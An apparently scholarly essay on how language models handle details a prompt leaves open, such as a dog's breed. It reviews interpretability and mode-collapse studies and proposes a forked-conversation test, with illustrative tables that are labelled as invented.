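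for 10 and 25 programs. So ten identical programs are not good evidence that the model had only one version available. Richter and Papadakis calculate that it would take about 300 identical programs to be 95% confident that other versions make up less than 1% of what the model writes.

The programs may also agree because one reading of the task is more natural. Many human programmers would probably include decimals when looking for the largest value in a mixed list, and a model that has considered both readings could still include them every time.

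### Oak, river and Elara

Shorter requests make the same pattern easier to see. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for one-word replies to 96 requests such as "Name a tree", repeating each request eight times. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers for trees, "carrot" 92% for vegetables, and "blue" about 81% for colours. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single word made up at least 80% of the answers. One of the requests was "Name a dog breed". The paper does not discuss the answers to it, but Parikh has published the transcripts.

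People give more varied answers than models do. In older data from American students, only 31% put oak first when they listed trees. In 18 of the 20 categories Parikh could compare, the models gave their most common answer more often than the students gave theirs. The comparison is rough, because the students were listing as many examples as they could.

These percentages combine many models, but single models also repeat themselves. On average, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave about 1.6 different answers in eight attempts at the same request, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 gave about 1.4. A model can also have its own stable default answers. Claude Fable 5, for example, chose gouda every time it had to name a cheese and mango every time it had to name a fruit.

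If a model nearly always chooses an oak when asked for a tree, that doesn't establish that its state contained a default oak, or that the prompt had fixed the choice, before it had to answer. We would expect the same consistency in either case, but it isn't enough to show that either is true. Similarly, answering "carrot" when asked to name a vegetable doesn't show that someone already had carrots in mind.

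Rewording a request can help show whether a model's answer is its default for the whole kind or depends on the exact prompt. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) gave four models 4,442 requests such as "Choose a random popular butterfly", 30 times each. They then put each request into 30 everyday scenarios, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. The model Olmo 3 7B chose the monarch in all the direct requests and in 93% of the scenarios. Asked for a random number, it chose 42 in 73% of the direct requests but in only 13% of the scenarios, where it chose 3 most often.

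On average, the models had a clear favourite answer for about half of the requests, and only about a quarter of those favourites stayed the same when the scenario changed. A favourite that recurs across scenarios, like the monarch, looks like a default for the kind. If the favourite changes, it may have depended on the original wording, or the new scenario may have overridden a default. For example, someone choosing a number for a raffle ticket may have reasons to avoid 42. Changing the request can also replace one default with another. When Parikh asked 44 of the models for an unusual fruit, the favourite changed from apple to durian, which made up 44% of the answers.

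Longer replies are harder to compare. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 replies from each of 25 models to each of 100 open requests. It used a program that turns each reply into a list of numbers, with similar lists for replies that are similar in meaning or wording. In 79% of cases, one model's replies to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, out of a maximum of 1. Replies from different models were also very similar.

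Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that two replies to the same request will look alike even if their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs they classed as expressing different ideas also had similarity scores above 0.8. Pairs from the original study scored that high two to three times as often, so sharing a request explains only part of the similarity.

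Schaeffer and colleagues also sorted 750 metaphors about time by content. Of the replies, 80.5% compared time to a river, while others compared it to a sculptor, a pickpocket, a weaver or one of many rarer things. These groups overlap because 132 replies offered the user several metaphors instead of choosing one. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so replies on other topics would probably be less repetitive.

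Names in stories vary more than these metaphors, but some still recur far too often. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) studied 20 models and found that two characters from the same model's stories share a first name 7.3% of the time on average. That is about how often names would match if each model picked at random from 14 equally likely names. Elara and Elias are among the most common. When the researchers gave models a list of names to avoid, the models overused other names instead.

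When a model fills in the same open detail in different ways, that is evidence against it representing one fixed instance and following it faithfully. The variation fits a weighted set of names equally well as it fits general content, with a name found only when a sentence needs one. The result with banned names also fits both descriptions, because the model could either move on to the next name in a set it already represented or find a new one at that point. One favourite with many rarer alternatives, as in the metaphors about time, could also come from a default that the model sometimes replaces.

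### When models ask

Chat models used to ask very few questions about unclear requests. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten models, the newest from the GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 generations, on questions such as "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for different films. Even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. When Su and Cardie asked the models directly whether a question was ambiguous, most recognised the ambiguous ones reasonably often, with many scores between 60% and 80%. But most also called many clear questions ambiguous, so these scores partly reflect a tendency to answer "ambiguous".

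Su and Cardie suggest, without testing it, that training rewards replies people find helpful, and that people would rather get an answer than be asked a question. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that instructing models to ask was not enough, because the models then asked about every request or asked questions too vague to be useful.

Newer results depend heavily on the task. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), researchers removed what the question was about, and five models asked for clarification or declined to answer in 33.7% of cases, with similar rates for all five. *LHAW* (2026) gave models long tasks with missing information and let them question a simulated user. Of the trials in which the model asked anything, 38% of GPT-5.2's included unnecessary questions, and 31% of the Gemini models' included questions that asked for too little.

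Some systems decide whether to ask a clarifying question by generating several answers and checking whether they differ. Richter and Papadakis simulated such a system with GPT-4.1-mini. On 11% to 49.7% of the tasks, depending on the benchmark, all the programs were wrong in the same way, so the system returned a wrong program without asking anything. When the programs are identical, neither the system nor a researcher can tell from them that the request left a detail open.

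These studies mostly concern requests that the model can't answer well without more information. But a model can respond well to "Write a few lines about a dog" without being told the breed, so not asking is no sign that it has already settled on one. If it does ask "What breed is the dog?", the breed is probably still open in the state that produced the question, much like one of Johnson's open places. However, the model may just have learned that assistants ask this kind of question, and it may already represent a labrador as the default in case the user doesn't care.

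### Why the range is so narrow

Researchers call this loss of variety mode collapse. One possible cause is that models learn the typical examples from their training data. Teotia and colleagues studied an image generator whose training images they knew and found a correlation of 0.85 between the variety in those images and the variety in the generator's default output. But a more common word is not always a more frequent answer. "Potato" is more common than "carrot", yet Parikh's models named potato only 4 times in 828 answers.

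Later stages of training also affect how a model fills in an open detail. After a model has learned to predict text (pretraining), developers usually train it to imitate example replies (supervised fine-tuning). They then often reward it for replies that people prefer or that pass automatic checks. In one series of models with public intermediate versions, Parikh found that the share of answers matching the overall favourite rose from 23% to 54% with supervised fine-tuning and hardly changed after that.

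Vo and colleagues found a more gradual change in a smaller model of the same family. It had a clear favourite answer for 17.8% of the requests after pretraining, 35.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 51.5% at the end of training. Almost all of the increase came from favourites that disappeared when the researchers changed the scenario. Favourites that remained when the scenario changed rose only from 9.8% of requests after pretraining to 12.6% at the end. This suggests that pretraining supplies most of the stable defaults, while later training adds answers that depend on the wording.

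Mozo Quesada and colleagues review work that attributes more of the problem to people's ratings. According to this work, people who compare replies tend to prefer familiar ones, so a model that learns from their ratings moves towards typical answers. They also cite Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one model's recurring stories about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in the data used after pretraining. Parikh's results suggest that ratings matter less, but one-word answers might not show how ratings affect whole stories.

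A model can give a narrower range of answers without having a more specific representation. Parikh compared the probabilities that pretrained models gave to about six popular answers in each category, and the overall favourite already had the highest probability in 56% to 68% of categories. Supervised fine-tuning did not increase that share, though in the largest model it made the favourite more probable. Lowering the temperature also makes the top answer more frequent, without changing the model's state. Fine-tuning does change the model's internal calculations, so it could have created a default, but the answers alone don't show whether it did.

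Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence about the cause in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*. They asked models for stories beginning "Once upon a time" and labelled features such as the setting and the main character's name. Among models that had only been pretrained, larger ones told more varied stories, but the trend reversed among fine-tuned models. The more closely a model matched the fine-tuning examples, the less its stories varied.

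They then changed pretraining by putting a short description of each document's topic and characters before its text. They also kept fine-tuning from changing how the model writes these descriptions. The resulting model writes a description first and then a story that fits it. In a model with 2.5 billion weights, this removed about 85% of the gap in variety between the fine-tuned and pretrained versions. The models were small, but showing that a change in training reduced the gap is better evidence than a correlation. If the description mentions a breed, readers can also see which one the model chose for that run before the story begins.

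## What do a model's internal states show about kinds and instances?

A model may write a story about a dog without mentioning its breed, or give inconsistent answers about something it was asked to choose secretly. Both behaviors are compatible with several descriptions of the model's internal state. Anyone with the model's weights can examine that state to see whether it has a representation of dogs in general that is separable from the representations of beagles and poodles. Without one, it is hard to see how a state could represent a dog and no breed. They can also check whether a detail that the prompt leaves open is already represented in the state before the model writes it.

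### Reading a state and changing it

Researchers usually read a model's internal state with a linear probe. To build one for coat colour, a researcher runs the model on many texts about brown dogs and white dogs and records the activations, a list of numbers, at one position and layer. She then finds a weight for each number so that the weighted sum is high for brown dogs and low for white ones. If the sum also separates new texts, the activations contain information about coat colour that a simple weighted sum can extract.

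Even if a probe can read this information from the activations, the model may not use it. To test whether it does, a researcher has to intervene, for example by adding the probe's "brown" direction to the activations (called steering). If the model then writes "brown" more often, and adding a random direction of the same size has no such effect, the model's output depends on the "brown" direction.

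Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, show that these two tests can give very different results. They had the model gpt-oss-20b navigate a small text-based maze with a key and a locked door. Before the model began to reason about a move, probes correctly identified whether it had the key in 100% of the test cases and located the model within one cell of its true position in 95.5%. Yet editing activations from which probes could easily read such information gave only limited control over the model's moves. Replacing its written reasoning with reasoning from another decision redirected the moves much more reliably.

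A failed edit is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the researcher may have edited the wrong layer or the model may also store the information elsewhere. A failed probe is also ambiguous, because the information may be absent or present in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

### Animal, dog and beagle as vectors

A vector is a list of numbers, which we can picture as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) proposed a rule for how the vectors for general and specific concepts should be related. Changing a bird into a fish changes which kind of animal it is, but not whether it is an animal, so the direction that separates one kind of animal from another should be at right angles to the direction for "animal". In the example from Choe's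 2025 conference slides on the paper, subtracting the vector for "animal" from the vector for "mammal" leaves a vector at right angles to the one for "animal".

Three numbers per word are enough to show how this works for dogs. The values here are invented.

| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| animal | (1, 0, 0) |
| dog | (1, 1, 0) |
| beagle | (1, 1, 1) |
| poodle | (1, 1, −2) |
| cat | (1, −1, 0) |

Two vectors are at right angles if multiplying their matching numbers and adding the results gives 0. Subtracting "animal" from "dog" leaves (0, 1, 0), which is at right angles to "animal", as the rule requires. Subtracting "dog" from "beagle" leaves (0, 0, 1), which is also at right angles to "dog".

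The vector for "dog" can serve as a test for dogs. Its dot product is 2 with "beagle", 2 with "poodle" and 0 with "cat". The third number, the only one in which the two breeds differ, doesn't affect the result. A state of (1, 1, 0) would pass the test with a 0 in the place for breed, which is what general content might look like.

Unfortunately, a weighted set might look the same. Suppose that the model represents several breeds at once by averaging their vectors, with a weight of two thirds on the beagle and one third on the poodle:

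$$\tfrac{2}{3}(1,1,1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(1,1,-2) = (1,1,0)$$

A weighted average of the vectors for instances of "dog" can exactly equal the vector for "dog", though with other weights it would differ. So finding the vector for a kind in a model's state doesn't by itself rule out that the state represents a mixture of its instances.

Park and colleagues tested their rule on the models Gemma and LLaMA-3, using more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. The angles they measured were roughly 90 degrees, as predicted. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) reports a similar arrangement for human languages in newer models, where the direction for the Germanic family is approximately at right angles to the differences among individual Germanic languages.

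Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, object that in spaces with so many dimensions such right angles are trivial, and that they appear even where they shouldn't. A simple case shows how this can happen. Give the words "beagle", "poodle", "cat" and "cow" each a random direction. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random directions are almost exactly at right angles to each other, so we can treat the four words as four separate axes. Now let "animal" be the average of all four words and "dog" the average of the first two:

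$$\text{animal} = (\tfrac14,\tfrac14,\tfrac14,\tfrac14), \qquad \text{dog} = (\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0,0)$$

Subtracting "animal" from "dog" leaves (¼, ¼, −¼, −¼), and the dot product of this difference with "animal" is 0, so the two are at right angles. The word vectors are random and contain no information about animals, so the right angle comes entirely from our choice of which words to average. Park and colleagues estimate their vectors in a more elaborate way, but the example shows why a right angle alone is weak evidence. It would be stronger evidence if a "dog" vector estimated from some breeds also picked out breeds left out of the estimate, which random vectors could not do.

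But chance doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, start from the fact that words close together in WordNet's hierarchy tend to occur close together in text. For example, "tree" occurs near "plant" more often than near "organism". They prove that if this tendency weakens steadily with distance in the hierarchy, the main directions among the word vectors divide the hierarchy from the top down. The first division separates animals from plants, and later ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. They found this order in both Gemma and word2vec, a much older method that gives each word a single vector based on the words around it.

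The geometry is real, but a model can acquire it without any special mechanism for handling kinds. The word2vec result also shows a limit of this line of evidence, because word2vec is a fixed table of words and has no state that could represent the dog in "A dog is asleep in the hall." The vectors in Gemma that show the pattern also come from a fixed table, which the model uses to turn its state into a score for each token. They are good evidence that the model's vocabulary distinguishes dogs from beagles, but they don't show what the model's state contains after it reads that sentence.

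### Why a feature for dogs can be silent about a beagle

Another tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a second network designed to break up the states themselves. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation vector by adding together a few of them. Researchers call each dictionary entry a latent and say that it fires when the autoencoder uses it. Ideally, each latent stands for one thing a person could name, such as dogs or the colour brown. Researchers might hope to find a latent that fires for every dog, plus one for each familiar breed. If the dog latent fired after "a dog" without any breed latent, that would look like general content.

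Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a problem with this hope. A general latent can fail to fire on some of the cases it should cover because a more specific latent fires instead. They call this feature absorption. It happens because the autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the activations accurately with as little total firing as possible.

Suppose the model represents a beagle by adding a "dog" direction and a "beagle" direction, each of length 1 and at right angles to the other. An autoencoder with one latent for each direction has to fire both at strength 1, for a total of 2. If the beagle latent instead points along the sum of the two directions, it can rebuild the same activation alone at a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Training penalises higher total strength, so it favours the second solution. The dog latent then fires for dogs in general and for rare breeds,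 but not for beagles.

In this example, a researcher who looked only at the dog latent would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent beagles as dogs. The model's activations for beagles still contain the "dog" direction, but the dog latent in the researcher's dictionary fails to detect it.

Breeds are especially prone to absorption because every beagle is a dog. But absorption also occurs when the specific feature sometimes appears without the general one. In a small artificial test, Chanin and colleagues made a specific feature occur with the general one 95% of the time and alone the other 5%. The general latent still fired when both were present, but noticeably more weakly. The word "boxer" might behave like this, since it usually means a dog but sometimes an athlete.

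Absorption also weakens the evidence from "A dog is asleep in the hall". Suppose the dog latent fires and no breed latent does. The model's state may represent no breed, or it may represent twenty breeds, each with a small weight. Reconstructing those breeds separately would take many active latents, and a sparse autoencoder is trained to use few, so training favors using the dog latent and leaving out the breeds. The lack of active breed latents is therefore much stronger evidence against the state representing one specific breed, such as beagle, than against it representing many breeds weakly.

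### Words, classes and their combinations

Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, measured general and specific information in the same activations without using a dictionary of latents. They chose words that occur in two grammatical classes, such as "walk", which can be a noun or a verb. They averaged a model's activations for each word in each class and split every average into four parts:

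$$M(\text{walk, verb}) = \mu + \alpha(\text{walk}) + \beta(\text{verb}) + \gamma(\text{walk, verb})$$

Here μ is the overall average, α is what "walk" has in both classes, and β is what all the verbs share. The last part, γ, is specific to "walk" as a verb, and neither the word nor the class accounts for it.

All four parts appeared in each of six models. For nouns and verbs, the word itself accounted for 66% to 85% of the variation among these averages, the class for 4% to 8%, and the combination for 10% to 24%. The directions for words and classes were almost at right angles, so removing the class direction left more than 99% of the word part in place. To that extent, the models have an abstract representation of "verb" that can be separated from any particular verb.

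After removing the shared class direction, the researchers trained a probe to tell noun uses of a word from verb uses of the same word. In the largest models, the probe was right 90% to 94% of the time, so the models also encode a word's class in ways specific to that word. If breeds work similarly, a researcher could delete the general "dog" direction from a model's internal state about a beagle and still find plenty of evidence in that state that the animal is a dog.

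Networks may produce some of this mixing on their own. When the researchers trained small networks on an artificial language with no word-specific combinations, they still detected a small combination part in 45% of the runs with the widest networks, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

The finding about verbs may not carry over to dogs, though, because "walk" can be either a noun or a verb, whereas a beagle is always a dog. The study also concerns fairly small models, with at most 1.4 billion weights. Its method is the part most relevant to the dispute about general ideas. Houghton and colleagues looked at activations because a system that stores only individual examples can make the same predictions as one that has learned an abstraction. Hume's thinker, who has particular ideas and a habit of using them generally, would be a system of the first type.

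### Rhymes and characters chosen in advance

Even if a model can represent a dog apart from any breed, it might add a breed as soon as it starts work on a story. The clearest case of a model preparing a word before writing it comes from poetry. Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it". Using a tool related to the sparse autoencoder, they found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active before the model wrote any of the second line. It then ended the line with "rabbit".

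The researchers also suppressed the "rabbit" feature, and the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green" instead, the line ended in "green", with different words leading up to it. The features therefore influenced how the model wrote the line, including the words before the last one.

This is good evidence that a state can contain several specific alternatives at once and that they can affect the text before any of them appears. It fits a weighted set better than a single fixed choice. But the alternatives here are words, which the model needs early because the line has to rhyme. The prompt "Write a story about a dog" creates no similar need for a breed. A feature for the word "rabbit" as a possible rhyme also needn't represent a rabbit, just as a poet can think of rhymes for "grab it" without picturing one.

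A story's main character is closer to the case of the dog. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (Dong et al., 2025) reports that probes on a model's activations for the prompt can predict features of the whole reply, including its length and which character a story will be about. This suggests, but does not prove, that the model has chosen the character before it begins.

The probes don't quite establish that. A probe learns from many different prompts, so if stories set on a farm are often about pigs and stories set in a forest are often about foxes, it can do well by detecting the setting. For a single prompt, the state is the same in every run, so the probe must make the same prediction each time. If that prompt leads to a labrador in 50% of stories, a beagle in 30% and a poodle in 20%, the best possible probe would always predict a labrador and be wrong half the time. Its success would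 reflect the odds, which all the rival descriptions of the state can explain.

### When an answer settles

Other researchers have tried to find the moment at which a preference becomes stable. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, asked the model Qwen3 4B whether the sum of four numbers was even. The model had to write five lines, the last of which gave the verdict "yes" or "no". At every token before the verdict, the researchers calculated how likely the model was to give each answer if the answer came next, and took the difference of the logarithms:

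$$\delta = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no})$$

They counted the preference as settled at the first point where δ favoured the model's eventual answer by at least 2 (odds of about 88 to 12) and never switched sides afterwards. On average, the verdict came about 43 tokens into the reply, and the preference settled 17 tokens before that. In a version that asked which of two sums was larger, the preference settled about five tokens into the reply, 31 tokens before the verdict. A stricter replication found shorter gaps.

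The preference tracked the answer the model was going to give, whether or not it was correct. In eight cases the preference settled on a wrong answer, which the model then gave.

An early preference is not very surprising for an arithmetic question, because the prompt determines the right answer and the model may have finished the sum before it reached the line for the verdict. But the model can't calculate the breed of a dog that nobody has described. The model also chose the most probable token at every step, so the prompt determined the verdict before the first token, even though the model's preference wasn't yet stable. A state can determine a detail without representing it, just as the starting position may determine the fortieth move of a chess program with fixed settings.

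Zhang and colleagues could also shift δ a little by steering the model, but this rarely reversed the preference and didn't reliably change the final answer. Their measure shows when the odds settle, but not whether the model relies on anything like a stored verdict.

In the maze experiment by Okcu and colleagues, sampling did make a difference. Their model reasoned at length before each move, at a temperature of 0.7. The researchers interrupted the reasoning at many points and forced the model to choose one of the four directions. In the first tenth of the reasoning, the model assigned an average probability of 35% to the move it eventually made, not much above the 25% of a random guess. In the final quarter, the average was 92%. The preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through the reasoning. When the researchers could identify where the written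 reasoning committed to a move, the forced choices had usually settled hundreds of tokens earlier.

Here the preference developed while the model was writing, well after the prompt and well before the announcement. If a preference for a breed developed the same way, the model could favour a labrador for several sentences before using the word. However, as with any probe question, asking for an answer may itself produce the preference.

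### Choosing between two documents

Assefa and Cho (2026), in *Hidden Commitment*, studied a choice more arbitrary than the answer to a sum. They gave a model a question and two documents with incompatible answers. One document might date the first Pokémon game to 1996 and the other to 1989. The model often answered from one document without mentioning the conflict. Assefa and Cho wanted to know when its activations began to show which document it would use.

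The researchers averaged the activations from cases in which the model used the first document, did the same for the second, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. In Qwen 0.8B, at the tokens where the model gave its answer, this direction correctly ranked a random pair of cases, one of each type, more than 99% of the time. It still worked when the researchers swapped the order of the documents, so it wasn't just tracking which came first. The signal was much weaker at the end of the prompt and at the first token of the reply.

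The steering results suggest that the direction affects which document the model uses, rather than just reflecting an answer the model is already writing. Without intervention, the model used the second document in 51.5% of 200 test cases. Pushing the activations one way along the direction raised that share to 74.7% of the cases with a clear answer, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 32.2%. Pushing them by the same amount in a random direction made almost no difference. In a second model, Gemma 3 1B, steering changed the document used in only 28 of 960 cases, compared with 2 for a random direction, so the effect there is real but small.

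Whether the model would tell the user about the conflict was easiest to detect from its state just before the reply began, so the weak early signal isn't due to a general difficulty in reading states at the end of a prompt. The state at that point carries some information about the form of the reply, but the particular answer becomes clear only as the model writes it. For a story about a dog, the comparable result would be a state that already indicates whether the story will mention a breed, but not which breed.

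That pattern is what we would expect if the model represents general content and adds the specific detail when it has to produce a word for it. The pattern also fits a weighted set in which both documents have similar weights until the model has to use one. A weak signal could also mean that the choice is present early in a form that an average can't detect. The models are tiny by current standards, and a larger model might select a source sooner.

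### Details that nobody gave to an image model

Most image models, in contrast to language models, start from random noise that can differ between runs with the same prompt. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (Zaleska, Popek et al., 2026) describes how such a model has to infer from this noise the details that a prompt leaves out, so a detail can be specific to one run from early in generation.

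In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) followed these details through the process. They trained a language model to take activations from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an image model that removes noise in 28 steps, and answer questions about the finished picture. Some questions were about things the prompt didn't mention. If the prompt specified only a capital letter A, for example, a question might be about its colour.

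At step 6, the reader could already answer many of these questions, including some about details that were still blurred or invisible in the unfinished picture. Layout, lighting and viewpoint were readable early and became only slightly easier to read in later steps, while colours, textures, clothing and the exact type of an object became much easier. People seem to build mental images in a similar order.

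The reader's answers also reflected something that affected the picture. The researchers adjusted the image model so that the reader would give a chosen answer at step 6, such as "pencil" when asked about the medium. Under the tightest limit on other changes, 41% of pictures came out as intended, compared with 17% for an existing method.

Still, the colour may already be decided at step 6 even if it can't be read there. Yamamoto and colleagues point out that a poor answer may mean either that the information is absent or that the reader can't extract it. The result also doesn't carry over directly to stories, which, unlike colour pictures, may never need a colour for the dog.

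### Beliefs about a hidden cause

The best evidence that a language model's state could be a weighted set comes from the work of Shai and colleagues on small transformers, which kept track of more than the odds of the next token. A dog story shows what such tracking involves. Suppose that each author has one of three breeds in mind, and that a reader starts with weights of 0.5 for labrador, 0.3 for beagle and 0.2 for poodle. The text then mentions that the dog plunged into a lake. Suppose also that authors thinking of a labrador write this 8% of the time, and the others 2% of the time. To update the weights, multiply each one by the matching percentage and rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

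$$(0.5 \times 0.08,\; 0.3 \times 0.02,\; 0.2 \times 0.02) = (0.04,\; 0.006,\; 0.004) \;\longrightarrow\; (0.8,\; 0.12,\; 0.08)$$

The lake has raised the weight on labradors from 0.5 to 0.8, although the text still hasn't named a breed.

Three weights that add up to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle with one corner for each breed. A point at the labrador corner means certainty that the dog is a labrador, and the lake moves the point towards that corner. Shai and colleagues looked for such a triangle in a transformer trained on data from an artificial source with three hidden states. They found a linear map from the network's activations to the triangle, and the resulting points lay close to those of an ideal observer who updates in this way.

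This supports a weighted set more strongly than any spread of answers could. The weights are on the hidden causes of the text, and they respond to evidence, which is one of Icard's conditions for calling a distribution someone's own uncertainty. But a linear map is still a probe, so it shows only that the weights are available in the activations. To show that a model uses weights on breeds, a researcher would have to move the point towards the labrador corner and find that the story became more likely to include a lake, before the text named any breed.

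A model that predicts stories well should also allow for authors who never give their dog a breed. Adding a fourth corner for "no breed in mind" turns its triangle into a pyramid. After "Write a story about a dog", most of the weight might lie at that corner. The state would then be a weighted set of alternatives, with the most weight on a dog of no particular breed.

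## How should a test on underspecified requests be built and scored?

The proposed test checks whether a model's state leaves the breed unspecified after the model has read "a dog" and before it has written anything about the animal. None of the experiments covered so far has run this test on dogs, but several have run parts of it with secret numbers, hangman words or conflicting documents. The experimenter needs a model with public weights to control the whole context, read exact probabilities and, in the last stage, change activations.

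### Four versions of one conversation

Each trial starts with a short scene, such as "Write a story that opens with a dog asleep in the hall." The experimenter prepares four versions of it.

| Condition | What the context contains | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Open | The scene, with no breed | The case in question |
| Stated | The scene and a sentence such as "The dog is a beagle", with a different breed from scene to scene | Shows how the model answers when the text settles the breed |
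| Silent choice | The scene and the instruction "Choose the dog's breed now and keep it to yourself" | Shows what the instruction does without any place to store a choice |
| Private note | The same visible words as the silent choice, plus hidden reasoning in which the model picked a breed | Shows what a real run-specific choice looks like |

In every version, the user asks for the reply "Ready", and the experimenter's program writes that reply instead of the model, so the wording can't vary between runs. The program then saves the model's state and opens a separate fork from it for each question. Shkolnikov built his guessing game this way and checked that no fork could affect another.

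The silent-choice and private-note versions look the same to a user, so only the note can explain a difference in their results. The stated version checks whether the model understands the questions. Models can report a choice planted in their context almost perfectly, so a model that fails this version has probably misunderstood the questions, and its answers in the other versions are weak evidence.

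The experimenter should also fork the story at later points, repeating the questions after one sentence and again after five, because each new sentence can narrow down the breed. This differs from hangman, where Baldelli and colleagues found the same overall pattern whether they forked the game after two, four, six or eight turns.

### Five things to measure

Most of the questions have short answers, so the experimenter can calculate the probability of each answer instead of estimating it by sampling. The probability of "Labrador retriever" is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Because "Labrador" is also the start of "Labrador retriever", the calculation has to include the token that ends the reply. The experimenter should add together the probabilities of different ways of writing the same breed, as Zhang and colleagues did for "yes" and "no", and report how much probability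 falls outside the listed answers. If the listed breeds together have only 10% of the probability, their relative odds are a poor guide to what the model would write.

The test should check whether the model says the breed is open, using two forms of the question "What breed is the dog?" The first form offers a list of breeds, "mixed breed", "it has a breed, but I can't tell which" and "nothing so far settles its breed". The last three need to be separate answers because they are different claims. The second form offers only the breeds and "mixed breed". It is included because people readily describe details they had left out of a mental image when they aren't given the option of saying they left them out. A breed named in reply to the second form is therefore no evidence that the model's state contained one.

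**How often forks agree.** The experimenter uses the list without the open answer. If a fork names breed b with probability $p_b$, two forks name the same breed with probability

$$A = \sum_b p_b^2$$

This is 0.38 for odds of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. It is 1 if the model always names the same breed, and 1/k if it spreads its answers evenly over k breeds. When the experimenter has only sampled answers, with $n_b$ of N forks naming breed b, she can estimate A by counting the pairs that match:

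$$\hat{A} = \frac{\sum_b n_b(n_b-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

Counts of 50, 30 and 20 in 100 forks give 0.374. Squaring the observed shares and adding them would give 0.38, but that method is too high on average because it counts each answer as agreeing with itself.

She should also calculate agreement between separate conversations with the same visible text. As in the secret-choice games, if answers agreed more within a conversation than between conversations, that would mean hidden text had persisted. This should happen in the private-note condition and never in the open one.

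**Whether answers survive rewording.** Shkolnikov wrote eight neutral versions of his question about the secret option. The dog test does the same and also shuffles the order of the breeds. If one wording gives odds $p_b$ and another gives $q_b$, answers to the two agree with probability $\sum_b p_b q_b$. Suppose that the second wording reverses the odds to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Agreement between the wordings is then

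$$0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.29$$

The rewording comes after the fork, so the saved state is the same in both cases, and the change must come from how the model answers. If the content is general, the named breed can change, but "nothing so far settles its breed" must remain the usual answer when the list includes it.

In some forks, the user names a breed by adding the sentence "The chihuahua lifted its head". The user then asks the model whether this sentence adds a detail about the dog, conflicts with something already settled, or introduces a second animal. The third option is included because "the chihuahua" could be another dog. A second wording, "The dog, a chihuahua, lifted its head", rules out a second dog. The user then asks for the dog's weight. The experimenter compares the model's estimate with its estimate for a scene that said "a chihuahua" from the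 beginning, because a model that had started from a labrador might still estimate too high.

The experimenter can test which conclusions the model draws by asking whether claims about the dog are true, false or left open by the text. A model with general content should accept claims that hold for every dog, such as that it is a mammal, and leave open claims that depend on the breed, such as that its coat is curly. The list also needs unfamiliar questions, such as whether the animal asleep in the hall could have given birth to a kitten, because "dogs are mammals" may appear thousands of times in the model's training data.

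### What each description predicts

The predictions below assume that the model's answers follow its state fairly closely. They use Labrador as the breed in the fixed and default cases.

| Description | "Nothing settles its breed" | Agreement between forks | Rewording | "The chihuahua" | Conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instance | Rare | Close to 1 | Labrador stays | Conflict, or a second dog | True of all dogs, and true of labradors |
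| General content | Common when offered | Any value, depending on learned associations | The open answer stays; the named breed may change | Added detail, with no trace of another breed | True of all dogs only |
| Weighted set | Common if no breed dominates | The sum of the squared weights | The odds stay roughly the same | Added detail if chihuahuas have some weight | True of all dogs; others in proportion to the weights |
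| Default instance | Common or rare | High | Labrador usually stays | Added detail, which replaces the labrador | True of all dogs, with tentative guesses about size and coat |
| No content about dogs | Whatever the training text makes likely | Any value | Likely to change with unfamiliar wording | Whatever the training text makes likely | Unreliable on unfamiliar questions |

The row for no content makes the weakest predictions, because a large enough table of probabilities could produce the results that any other row predicts. The row for a fixed instance makes the strongest predictions, but only if the model accurately reports the breed of the dog it represents.

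### An invented set of results

Suppose a model gives these results, which are invented for illustration and averaged over all the scenes. The last row covers claims true of only one breed, which is the stated breed, the breed in the note or, in the two conditions with neither, the labrador.

| Measure | Open | Stated | Silent choice | Private note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses "nothing settles its breed" when offered | 86% | 2% | 12% | 4% |
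| Declines to name a breed when the list has no such answer | 9% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Agreement between forks of one conversation | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| Agreement between conversations with the same visible text | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Agreement between wordings | 0.29 | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| Treats the chihuahua as an added detail | 93% | 3% | 58% | 6% |
| Accepts claims true of every dog | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
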